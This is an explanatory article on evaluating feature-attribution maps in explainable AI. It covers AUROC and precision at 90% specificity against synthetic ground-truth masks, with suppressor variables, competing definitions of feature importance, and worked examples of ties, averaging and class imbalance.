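# AUROC and precision at 90% specificity as scores for feature-attribution explanations

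## Attribution maps, ground-truth masks and the errors to be counted

Feature attribution is the most common way of explaining what a machine-learning model does with its input features, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in a patient's record. An attribution method takes a trained model, often with one particular input, and gives each feature a number meant to reflect its importance. Together, these numbers form the attribution map. For images, researchers usually draw it as a heat map over the picture, and many call it a saliency map.

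*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from the paper that introduced LIME, a method that imitates a complicated model near a single case with a simple linear one. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and the attribution map presents sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. With invented numbers, the scores might be 0.5 for sneezing, 0.3 for headache, −0.2 for no fatigue and 0 for body weight. The doctor uses the map to decide whether to trust the prediction. Some methods produce a new map for each patient, while others produce a single map for the whole model, so that a feature such as age has the same score for every patient.

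An attribution map can be wrong. An experimenter who knows which features are truly important can score the map as a detector of those features. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) did this with two scores in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random important feature scores higher than a random unimportant one. The precision at 90% specificity (PREC90) is roughly the share of truly important features among those that pass a strict threshold. Both scores require a reference answer and a way of counting errors against it.

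### Why looking at the maps is not enough

Much of the field has judged attribution methods by looking at their maps to see whether they make sense. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that applied papers on detecting AI-generated images typically show a few maps as illustration, so readers can't tell whether a map is informative or the method highlights the same part of every picture.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the visual appeal of attribution maps does not reveal which methods depend on what the model has learned. They found that the maps from several methods looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. They then replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, starting from the top layer. Under integrated gradients, a popular method that sums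 the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomized. In another test they trained models on randomly shuffled labels, and some of the resulting maps still looked plausible enough to mislead an analyst. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, did respond to the randomized weights.

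A more recent experiment goes further by varying whether a feature helps to predict the class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat images and 4,800 dog images. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it helped to tell the classes apart. In the second, it appeared on half of the images in each class, so it did not help. The third had no watermarks. The models trained on the first version did use the watermark, since their predictions became markedly worse when it was no longer linked to the class in the test images.

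The maps hardly reflected any of this. Whenever a test image had a watermark, all five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of the average pixel, regardless of the model's training data. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45 to 67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for 2 to 3%. Someone who saw only the maps from the first version would have concluded that the method had exposed a shortcut, but the same method also highlighted the watermark in models that had no such shortcut.

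Asking experts instead of casual observers does not solve the problem. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out that an expert may reject a correct map because the model has learned a pattern nobody yet knows about, or accept a wrong one because it matches what the expert already believed.

### A mask by construction

Scoring an attribution map requires an answer key that marks the important features, and real data have none. An outline of the dog in a photograph cannot serve as one, because a model may also use the grass behind the dog. Synthetic data solve this problem because the experimenter decides which features carry the signal and records them before any model is trained. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), for instance, describes a dataset of filled or empty circles, squares and triangles drawn over crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes have no bearing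 on which shape an image contains, so any importance assigned to them is an error.

Wilming and colleagues built something more austere, images of 8 × 8 pixels, each a weighted sum of three ingredients:

x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η

Here y is the class of the image, either −1 or 1, and a is a fixed pattern of 64 numbers that gives how strongly each pixel reflects the class. A second fixed pattern d, the distractor, is multiplied by ρ, a random number drawn for each image independently of its class. η is noise that is correlated across pixels, and the three λs set the proportions of the mixture. The class pattern has a blob in the upper left corner and one of opposite sign in the lower left. The distractor pattern has blobs in the upper left and upper right.

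The ground-truth mask labels each feature as important if a is nonzero there and unimportant if a is zero. A pixel for which a is zero behaves the same way in both classes, so its value alone gives no information about the class. This is true of every pixel in the right half of the image. The mask assumes that an important feature must have a statistical association with the target. Other researchers, including Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead define importance by a feature's influence on the model's output.

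### Counting errors on a single map

Given a ground-truth mask, each feature can be treated as a case to classify. The mask gives the feature's true label, and the attribution map gives its predicted label once a threshold is chosen. A feature counts as "detected" if its score reaches the threshold and as undetected otherwise. Physicians evaluate diagnostic tests against a gold standard in the same way and with the same vocabulary, but a medical study needs many patients to fill its table, while a single attribution map contains many features.

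Suppose that an 8 × 8 image has 24 important pixels and 40 unimportant ones, and that at some threshold the map yields these invented counts:

| | Important (24) | Unimportant (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reaches the threshold | 18 true positives | 4 false positives | 22 |
| Score falls below the threshold | 6 false negatives | 36 true negatives | 42 |

A false positive is an unimportant feature that the map has flagged, and a false negative is an important feature that it has missed. Three rates summarise the table:

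- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of important features that reach the threshold: 18/24, or 75%.
- Specificity is the share of unimportant features that fall below it: 36/40, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of features reaching the threshold that are important: 18/22, or about 82%. Medical writers call it the positive predictive value.

Sensitivity is calculated from the first column alone and specificity from the second. Precision is calculated from the top row, which spans both columns, so it depends on prevalence, the share of all features that are important. In another image with only 4 important pixels and 60 unimportant ones, a map with the same 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 3 important pixels and 6 unimportant ones. Precision drops to a third, although the map separates the two groups as well as before.

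Raising the threshold can only move features from the top row to the bottom one, so false positives fall or stay the same, while false negatives rise or stay the same. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, illustrate this trade-off with a blood marker for prostate cancer, adjusted for the size of the gland, in 2,162 men. A cut-off of 0.05 gave a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 3%. At 0.08 the figures were 98% and 16%, and at 0.15 they were 72% and 57%. The right cut-off depends on which of the two errors does more harm, and the same holds for attribution maps.

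### Suppressor variables

One kind of false positive can arise even when the model is good. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels that record from a subject under two experimental conditions. The first channel picks up the brain signal of interest and a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves only the brain signal, so the best linear classifier gives the channels the weights 1 and −1. Anyone who reads the size of a weight as importance will wrongly conclude that the brain signal is equally present in both channels.

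The second channel is a suppressor variable: unrelated to the target on its own, it helps the model by cancelling noise in another feature. Wilming and colleagues put the example in a general form. Let s be the signal and ρ the distractor, two random quantities that vary independently of each other, and let a₁, d₁ and d₂ be constants other than zero. Then

x₁ = a₁s + d₁ρ
x₂ = d₂ρ
y = s

The task is to predict y from x₁ and x₂ with a linear model, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Inserting the first two equations and collecting terms gives

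f = w₁a₁·s + (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)·ρ

A perfect prediction requires f to equal s whatever values s and ρ happen to take. The factor in front of s must therefore be 1, and the factor in front of ρ must be 0:

w₁a₁ = 1, hence w₁ = 1/a₁
w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ = 0, hence w₂ = −d₁/(a₁d₂)

Since d₁ is not zero, w₂ is not zero either. But x₂ is only a multiple of ρ, which is independent of s and therefore of y, so a model given only x₂ could do no better than guess. The weight on x₂ can be larger in magnitude than the weight on x₁, because |w₂/w₁| = |d₁/d₂|. With a₁ = 1, d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, the weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2. When s = 1 and ρ = 3, the inputs are x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 3, and the model computes 7 − 6 = 1, which is correct.

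The effect also occurs when the noise does not cancel exactly. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses two classes that differ only in x₁, with Gaussian noise on both features. If the noise has standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c, the optimal weights satisfy w₂/w₁ = −cσ₁/σ₂, so the weight on x₂ is zero only when the noise is uncorrelated. An earlier example by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues fits the formula: the noise in their two channels has covariance −0.30, the second channel has variance 0.15, and the best classifier gives that channel twice the weight of the first. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second alone, but using both raises it to 0.92.

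Wilming and colleagues describe how a patient's sex could act as a suppressor in medical diagnosis. In their example, a disease has a reliable physiological marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees sex highlighted in the map may well conclude, wrongly, that sex is linked to the disease.

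For a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the weight vector. An attribution method that reports gradients will therefore give x₂ a nonzero score, and in the example with weights 1 and −2, x₂ will get the larger absolute score. The mask for this model marks x₁ but not x₂, so any threshold low enough to include x₁ also produces a false positive at x₂. In the 8 × 8 images, the upper right corner corresponds to x₂. It contains the distractor but not the signal, and a good classifier needs it to remove the distractor from the upper left corner, where the two overlap.

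### Why one score did not suffice

Under this mask, a false positive is stronger evidence of a faulty explanation than a false negative. The mask marks every feature that is statistically associated with the target. A method *may* highlight any of these features, but a particular model need not use them all. If two neighbouring pixels in the lower left blob carry much the same information, a model may need only one of them. A map that gives the other a low score may then describe the model accurately, yet the table records a false negative. A high score for a pixel with no association to the class cannot be defended in this way, at least if one accepts the definition behind the mask.

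Wilming and colleagues said they reported PREC90 alongside AUROC because they wanted to penalise false negatives much less than false positives. They measured precision at a high threshold, on the view that a good method should give its highest scores only to truly important features. Important features with low scores were not supposed to affect the result.

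## Preparing the mask and the map before scoring

AUROC and PREC90 compare a map with a mask, and the experimenter has to make several choices to prepare both. The most consequential is how to define an important feature, because this definition can reverse the ranking of two attribution methods.

### Two definitions of an important feature

Wilming and colleagues define importance through the data. Their set of important features is

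F_dep = {d : X_d and Y are statistically dependent}

where X_d is the value of feature d across the dataset and Y is the target. No model appears in the formula. An experimenter can therefore fill in the mask before training anything and use it for every model and every attribution method. With real data, a statistical test can estimate the set one feature at a time.

The alternative is to define importance through the model: a feature is important if changing it changes the output. In a linear model, these are the features with nonzero weights. For other models, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure importance by intervention:

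g_j = f(x) − f(x∖S_j)

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x, S_j is a group of features, and x∖S_j is the same input without that group. The images come from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with six parts (beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body) whose combination determines the class. Since the images are synthetic, an experimenter can remove a wing and restore the background behind it. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird resembles images the model was trained on. In a photograph, the experimenter would have to guess what was behind the wing, and the output might change only because the filled-in patch looks odd. The result g_j is a graded number, so a yes/no mask needs one more rule, such as counting a part as important if |g_j| exceeds some small value.

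The suppressor example shows how much depends on the definition. With x₁ = s + 2ρ, x₂ = ρ and y = s, the best linear model has the weights 1 and −2. Suppose there is also a third feature, x₃, which is pure noise and has weight 0. The data-based mask marks only x₁, while the model-based mask marks x₁ and x₂. Now take two maps. One contains the absolute weights, and the other contains the absolute covariance of each feature with the model's output, known as the linear activation pattern. The output equals s, so its covariance with x₂ is zero. If s has variance 1, the results are:

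| Map | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | AUROC, data-based mask | AUROC, model-based mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Absolute covariance with the output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

Under the data-based mask, the high weight on x₂ is a false positive. The weight map scores x₁ above x₃ but below x₂, so its AUROC is 0.5. The model-based mask also counts x₂ as a positive, which raises the weight map's AUROC to 1. The covariance map gives x₂ the same score as x₃, so its AUROC under this mask is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

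### The case for each definition

Haufe and colleagues observe that doctors use attribution maps to check a diagnosis, scientists use them to find new associations, and others use them to decide what to change to get a better outcome. All of these people assume that a highlighted feature is related to the target, so Haufe and colleagues treat this as a minimum requirement, which they call the statistical association property. They also note that a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex in a hiring model does not by itself show whether the model exploits the attribute or uses it as a suppressor.

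They also question whether a model "uses" a feature in any sense that is separate from the data. Suppose x₁ = y − x₂, with x₂ independent of y. The best model adds the two features and recovers y exactly. If x₂ changes in the world, x₁ changes with it and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits x₂ while holding x₁ fixed, which generally creates an input that the real process would not produce. Many tests of attribution methods make this kind of edit. They delete a highlighted feature and count any drop in accuracy in the map's favour, so maps that highlight suppressors such as x₂ score well.

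Miró-Nicolau and colleagues want an explanation to describe how the model arrives at its output, even when the model relies on spurious correlations. Scoring against a data-based mask can penalise a map for doing this. If a badly trained model relies on noise in some pixel, a map that correctly highlights that pixel gets a false positive there, even though it would help a developer find the bug. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *XAI-Units* that ground truth derived from synthetic data need not match how an imperfect model trained on those data works. They therefore write the weights of small networks by hand, so that the mechanism is known and the accuracy is perfect.

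Each definition also has a technical weakness. With the model-based one, the reference answer depends on the choice of intervention. For tables of data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues let three features take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and intervene by lowering a feature by one step. The resulting change, f(x) − f(x with x_j lowered by 0.01), is roughly 0.01 times the derivative of f with respect to x_j, so the reference answer is almost the gradient. As expected, the gradient method came first, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the runner-up. Removing one component at a time can also hide importance. If a model needs either of two parts but not both, removing one leaves the output unchanged, and both parts are scored as unimportant.

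The data-based definition misses features that are informative only in combination. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built 64 × 64 pixel images containing tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. In one task, every image contains a T and an L, each either bright or dark. The two shapes have the same brightness in one class and different brightness in the other. Any single pixel of either shape is bright equally often in both classes, so it is independent of the class. The formula for F_dep therefore leaves out every pixel, and the mask would be empty. Clark, Wilming and Haufe mark both shapes anyway, because the class depends on them by construction. They call this equivalent to the earlier definition, but that is true only if one tests features jointly.

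In a simpler task, a T appears in the upper left for one class and an L in the lower right for the other. The absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L, so the mask includes both places in every image.

The same disagreement appears in the literature on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds over all the orders in which they could become known. The calculation needs stand-in values for features not yet known. The interventional version draws them without regard to the known features, while the conditional version draws them from their distribution given the known features. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional version for almost every use. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management because the interventional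 version evaluates the model on inputs that never occur in real data.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between interventional and conditional attributions depends on the application, and tested both in two settings. The first used a model that predicted loan defaults. Hypothetical applicants changed their features to the average one by one, starting with the most important, and following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional one. The second used the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a drug response simulated from 40 of them. When the model used few features, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one did.

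Conditional Shapley values still do not satisfy the data-based definition. In the suppressor example, knowing x₂ alone does not change the prediction, but learning it after x₁ changes the prediction from E[y | x₁] to y. Averaging over the two orders gives x₂ an attribution of ½(y − E[y | x₁]), which is generally not zero.

The choice of mask should therefore depend on the purpose of the explanation. The model-based mask is the natural choice for debugging a particular model, and the data-based mask for drawing conclusions about a disease or any other target. PREC90 was meant to be lenient towards missed features, which suits the data-based mask better, because a feature missed under a good model-based mask is a real omission.

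### What attributions respond to in practice

The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues casts doubt on an assumption behind both definitions, that attributions mainly reflect either the data or the model. As a control, they measured the relative importance of the watermarked area in the output of an edge filter and in the raw image, neither of which involves a model. The presence of a watermark accounted for 39% of the variation with the edge filter and 51% with the raw image, not far from the 45 to 67% for the attribution methods.

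The models themselves did rely on an informative watermark: their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes. (AUROC here measures how well the classifier tells cats from dogs, not the quality of its maps.)

Training did affect the maps in one comparison. The maps gave the watermark *more* importance for models trained without watermarks than for the others, and this difference accounted for up to 33% of the variation. This contradicts the data-based view, since the watermark had no relation to the class in those models' training data. It less clearly contradicts the model-based view, since the watermark did affect these models' output. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had a watermark. The watermark's relative importance in the maps does not show how large that effect was.

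Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures and the classifiers' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but several maps changed. With gradient SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, the bright watermark now lowered the importance of its area. The same happened with one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, and with integrated gradients in two of the three training settings. Part of the reason is that integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's distance from a blank input, so a pixel coded near 0 gets little importance almost regardless of the model.

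A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, some darkened or brightened. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images, regardless of what the model had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, reacted noticeably only when lightness had been informative in training. All these results come from one type of network with default settings, and the researchers did not control which other features of the photographs were informative.

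In a benchmark, the features in the mask may also be the most conspicuous ones, in which case a method that only follows brightness or edges will score well. Clark and colleagues recommend matching the important features to their surroundings in brightness and contrast. Another check that takes little effort is to score the raw image and the output of an edge filter as if they were attribution maps, as Clark, Wilming and Haufe did. If an attribution method cannot beat both, its score is not evidence that it needs the model.

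### Negative scores and the resolution of the map

In the flu example, the absence of fatigue scores −0.2, which is lower than body weight's 0, even though the −0.2 means it counts as evidence and the 0 means body weight is irrelevant. If the mask marks the three symptom features as important and body weight as unimportant, only two of the three rank above body weight by raw score, so AUROC is 2/3. Ranking by absolute value puts all three above body weight and raises AUROC to 1.

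The problem is worse in the 8 × 8 images, where the class pattern has two blobs of opposite sign and the mask marks both. If the blobs were equally large, a map that reproduced the pattern perfectly would rank one blob above every unimportant pixel and the other below them all, giving an AUROC of 0.5. Wilming and colleagues therefore score the map's absolute values.

Discarding the map's signs removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class. A map with every sign reversed, in which sneezing counts against flu, gets the same score as the original. Comparing the map with a yes/no mask cannot reveal this error, because the mask has no signs either. Testing whether the signs are correct requires a signed reference, such as the class pattern itself.

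The map must also have exactly one score for each entry in the mask. A colour image has three input values per pixel, whereas a mask usually has one entry. Clark and colleagues take the absolute value of the score in each colour channel and then average the three. For scores of 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, this gives 0.4, whereas averaging before taking the absolute value gives 0.

Other methods score whole regions. For images, LIME often scores superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. One can copy each region's score to all its pixels or convert the mask to one label per region. Copying gives large regions more weight, so a bird's body of 5,000 pixels would count a hundred times as much as an eye of 50. Scoring by region weights them equally but can leave very few regions for PREC90. With six regions, of which at most five are unimportant, a single false positive lowers specificity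 to 80% or less, so only 100% specificity meets the 90% requirement.

The regions alone can produce a good score. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested methods on black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, using a variant of AUROC that takes its unimportant pixels from random locations. LIME scored 0.93 and KernelSHAP, another approximation of Shapley values, scored 0.85, while the other four methods scored between 0.50 and 0.57. LIME and KernelSHAP both worked on superpixels, which had already separated the bird from the background. But LIME came last on a measure of how well the map's distribution of importance matched the true one, scoring 0.29 while the best methods scored 0.38.

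### One map per input or one global map

Methods that produce a single map for the whole model have one score per model. Methods that produce a map for each input offer a choice: score every map separately, or average them first. Wilming and colleagues do both, with the average

s_global,d = (1/N) · Σₙ |s_d(xₙ)|

where s_d(xₙ) is the score of feature d in the map for input xₙ and N is the number of inputs. The absolute value comes first because signed scores can cancel. If a method multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, for instance, an important pixel tends to have opposite signs in the two classes, and the signed average is close to zero.

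Averaging maps over many inputs reduces noise as long as the noise varies from input to input and the signal stays in place. Suppose the true score is 1 for an important pixel and 0 for an unimportant one, and each map adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. In a single map, the important pixel has the larger absolute score about 64% of the time, so the expected AUROC is 0.64. Over many maps, the absolute score averages 1.17 for the important pixel and 0.80 for the unimportant one. With 200 inputs, the size of the validation sets in the 2022 benchmark, this gap of 0.37 is about five times its standard error, and AUROC is practically 1.

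Averaging absolute values does not remove the noise, though, because they cannot cancel each other out. An unimportant pixel with noise of standard deviation 2 would average 1.60 and outrank the important one. Averaging also does not remove errors that recur in every map. A linear model has the same gradient for all inputs, so a suppressor keeps its full score no matter how many maps are averaged.

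A global map makes no sense when the signal moves between images. In another of the *XAI-TRIS* tasks, a T or an L appears at a random position and rotation, covering 64 of the 4,096 pixels before blurring. Even if every map highlighted the shape perfectly, a typical pixel would be highlighted in only a percent or two of the images, so the average would be nearly uniform. There is also no fixed mask to compare the average with. Clark, Wilming and Haufe therefore give each image its own mask and compute no global map for this task.

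Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, use a model that answers questions about pictures of three-dimensional shapes. The mask marks the objects that matter for the particular question, so the same image can have different masks. The benchmark has about 140,000 questions on 10,000 images.

Masks that vary between inputs also test whether a method's maps depend on the input. If the mask is the same for every input, a method can score perfectly by returning the same map every time. Wilming and colleagues noticed a tendency of this kind in PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods that use statistics of the training data. The methods' maps for single images closely matched their global maps and barely resembled the images themselves. Someone deciding whether to trust the map for one patient needs scores for single maps,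 preferably from data in which the important features differ between cases.

### Whether to include misclassified inputs

When a model gets an input wrong, it may not have used the features in a data-based mask, so a low score could be due to the model rather than the explanation. To avoid this, Clark, Wilming and Haufe required a test accuracy of about 80% and scored only images that every suitable model had classified correctly. Arras and colleagues also concentrated on questions that their model answered correctly.

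Correct answers can still be guesses. A model that recognises 60% of the images in a two-class task and guesses on the rest will be right about 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. The filter also favours easy inputs and excludes the cases in which a user most needs a reliable explanation, and outside a benchmark the user does not know which cases those are.

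Wilming and colleagues scored all validation images, even in a condition without any class signal, where chance-level scores were a useful check on the procedure. With a model-based mask, there is no need to exclude misclassified inputs because, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out, the effect of removing a component is well defined whether or not the prediction is correct. They include a time-series classifier with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.63. With a data-based mask, it is best to report scores for all inputs and for the correctly classified ones, along with the number of inputs in each group.

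## Computing AUROC for an attribution map

Even after an experimenter has fixed the mask and reduced the map to one absolute score per feature, the error counts depend on the threshold. AUROC removes this dependence by combining the results from all thresholds.

### The ROC curve of one map

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold falls from above the highest score in the map, where no feature reaches it, to the lowest score, where every feature does. The false-positive rate is the share of unimportant features that reach the threshold, or 1 minus specificity. The curve begins at (0, 0) and ends at (1, 1). Each important feature that reaches the threshold moves the curve up by 1/P, and each unimportant one moves it to the right by 1/N.

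Take a map of ten features, three important (I) and seven unimportant (U), whose scores put them in the order I U I U U I U U U U, from highest to lowest. The curve passes through these points:

| Threshold equal to the score of | Label | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st feature | I | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2nd feature | U | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 3rd feature | I | 2/3 | 1/7 |
| 4th feature | U | 2/3 | 2/7 |
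| 5th feature | U | 2/3 | 3/7 |
| 6th feature | I | 1 | 3/7 |
| 10th feature | U | 1 | 1 |

The curve for a perfect map runs straight up the left edge and then along the top. Random scores give, on average, the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

### Three ways to compute the area

AUROC is the area under this curve:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ sensitivity d(false-positive rate)

In the example, the curve has height 1/3 over a width of 1/7, height 2/3 over a width of 2/7, and height 1 over the remaining 4/7. The area is 1/21 + 4/21 + 12/21 = 17/21, or 0.81.

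The same number comes from counting pairs. Each step to the right adds a column to the area. Its width is 1/N, and its height is the share of important features that score higher than the unimportant feature causing the step. Adding up the columns therefore counts the pairs of one important and one unimportant feature in which the important one scores higher, and divides the count by the number of pairs:

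AUROC = (1/PN) · Σᵢ Σⱼ [1(sᵢ > sⱼ) + ½ · 1(sᵢ = sⱼ)]

Here i runs over the important features, j runs over the unimportant ones, s is a feature's score, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The three important features in the example score higher than 7, 6 and 4 unimportant ones, respectively, so the important feature has the higher score in 17 of the 21 pairs.

Counting pairs one by one is slow for large images. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with a tenth of them important has about 227 million pairs. Sorting the scores once is enough, however. Give the lowest score rank 1 and the highest rank P + N, and let R be the sum of the ranks of the important features. A feature's rank is the number of features it outscores, plus one for itself. R therefore counts all the pairs that the important features win against unimportant ones, plus a contribution from the important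 features alone, which is always 1 + 2 + … + P = P(P + 1)/2. Subtracting that contribution gives

AUROC = (R − P(P + 1)/2) / (PN)

In the example, the important features have ranks 10, 8 and 5, so R = 23 and AUROC = (23 − 6)/21 = 17/21. The numerator is the Mann–Whitney U statistic. Tied features each receive the average of the ranks they occupy, which is equivalent to counting each tied pair as half.

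The rule for ties matters a lot for sparse maps. Suppose the map keeps the scores of its top two features and sets the other eight to zero. The important feature in first place still ranks above all seven unimportant ones. The other two important features each rank below the unimportant one in second place and tie with the remaining six, and for each of them the six ties count as three correctly ordered pairs. AUROC falls to (7 + 3 + 3)/21, or 0.62. On the curve, the last segment is a sloping line because the eight tied features reach the threshold together.

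Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, describe two other ways to treat ties. Putting the positives first within the tied group would give this sparse map 19/21 (0.90), and putting the negatives first would give 7/21 (0.33). They say plotting tools normally use either the average of the two, which is equivalent to counting each tie as half, or the lower bound. When scoring sparse maps, it is worth checking which rule the software applies.

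### Only the order of the scores matters

These formulas depend only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing rescaling, such as squaring the absolute scores or dividing them all by the largest, leaves AUROC unchanged. Researchers can therefore compare methods whose scores have different units, such as gradients and Shapley values, without first putting them on a common scale. Capping the highest few per cent of scores, a common step before drawing a heat map, can change AUROC because it creates ties.

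The drawback of AUROC is that it ignores the size of the gap between scores. If all important features score 1.00 and all unimportant ones 0.99, AUROC is 1, although a heat map of those scores would look like one uniform colour.

The freedom to rescale also applies only to one map at a time, because when several maps are averaged into a global one, the ranking depends on the sizes of the scores. Suppose feature A scores 1 and 1 in two maps, while feature B scores 0 and 1.9. A has the higher average, 1 against 0.95, but squaring the scores before averaging puts B ahead, 1.81 against 1.

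Pooling the features of many images into one list has a similar effect. For example, two images might have two features each, with the important feature scoring 0.9 and the unimportant one 0.5 in the first image, and 0.3 and 0.1 in the second. Each map has an AUROC of 1. In the pooled list, however, the important feature with 0.3 ranks below the unimportant feature with 0.5 from the other image, so AUROC is 3/4. Computing AUROC for each map and then averaging avoids such comparisons between images.

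### When few features are important

A mask with few important features makes AUROC noisy. With a single important feature, AUROC is just the share of unimportant features that it outscores, so one unlucky score can ruin the result. If a map puts the features in a random order, the standard deviation of AUROC around 0.5 is

√[(P + N + 1) / (12PN)]

For three important and seven unimportant features, the standard deviation of a random order's AUROC is 0.21. The score of 0.81 in the example is therefore weak evidence that the map is any good. Of the 120 possible arrangements of three I's and seven U's, 11 score at least as high, so a random order would do so about 9% of the time. For an 8 × 8 image, the standard deviation is 0.08 with 24 important pixels and 0.15 with 4.

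Adding unimportant pixels hardly reduces the standard deviation, which approaches 1/√(12P) as N grows. Scoring more images does reduce the uncertainty. Real maps are also smoother than random ones. If neighbouring pixels get similar scores, those scores aren't independent, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

Noise aside, lowering prevalence does not change AUROC if the unimportant features keep the same distribution of scores. If each unimportant feature in the ten-feature example is replaced with ten copies that have the same score, there are 70 unimportant features and 210 pairs. The important feature has the higher score in 170 of those pairs, so AUROC is still 0.81, although prevalence has dropped from 30% to 4%. Precision at the threshold that just includes all three important features falls from 3/6 to 3/33.

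The second change keeps the original ten features and adds 70 unimportant ones that score lower than all of them. Prevalence again drops to about 4%, but each important feature now outscores 70 more unimportant features. This brings the total to 17 + 210 = 227 of 231 pairs, and AUROC rises to 0.98. Precision at the same threshold stays at 3/6.

AUROC therefore does not depend on prevalence as such. It rises when the added features are easy to recognise as unimportant. If A is the original AUROC and the experimenter adds M features that rank below all the others, the new value is

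1 − (1 − A) · N/(N + M)

so the shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by the factor N/(N + M). A blank border around a medical scan can have this effect. When the number of unimportant pixels grows tenfold in this way, two methods with scores of 0.80 and 0.60 move up to 0.98 and 0.96. Their order is the same, but both now look excellent and the gap between them looks trivial. The order itself can change if one of the methods puts noise in the border. A benchmark should therefore state P and N, and where images have large empty areas, it should also give the AUROC without them.

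### The dispute over class imbalance

Important pixels are usually much rarer than unimportant ones, which makes the data imbalanced, and a common warning is that AUROC overstates a detector's performance on such data. Suppose an image has 64 × 64 pixels, 64 of them important, and a map gives its 300 highest scores to unimportant pixels and the next 64 to the important ones. The map's AUROC is 3,732/4,032, or 0.93, even though none of its top 300 pixels is important.

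Saito and Rehmsmeier supported the warning with simulated classifiers. They drew scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times. The ROC curves and their areas were the same in both settings. At one point on the curve, sensitivity was 50% and the false-positive rate was 16%. This gave 500 true positives in both settings, but 160 false positives with 1,000 negatives and 1,600 with 10,000. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, but the ROC plot did not show the drop. They recommended plotting precision against sensitivity instead. The area under that curve, or AUPRC, is closely related to a score called average precision.

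Their simulation also showed a problem unrelated to class imbalance. Two of the classifiers had the same AUROC, 0.8, but one ranked many more positives near the top. Based on the score distributions used in the simulation, that classifier detects 56% of the positives at 90% specificity and the other detects 34%, whatever the ratio of positives to negatives. This gap is serious for attribution maps because people tend to look at the brightest part of a heat map.

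AUROC and AUPRC also gave conflicting rankings on real data. Saito and Rehmsmeier compared programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules. On a dataset with 111 genuine genes among 13,555 candidates, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder had the higher AUPRC (0.106, against 0.054).

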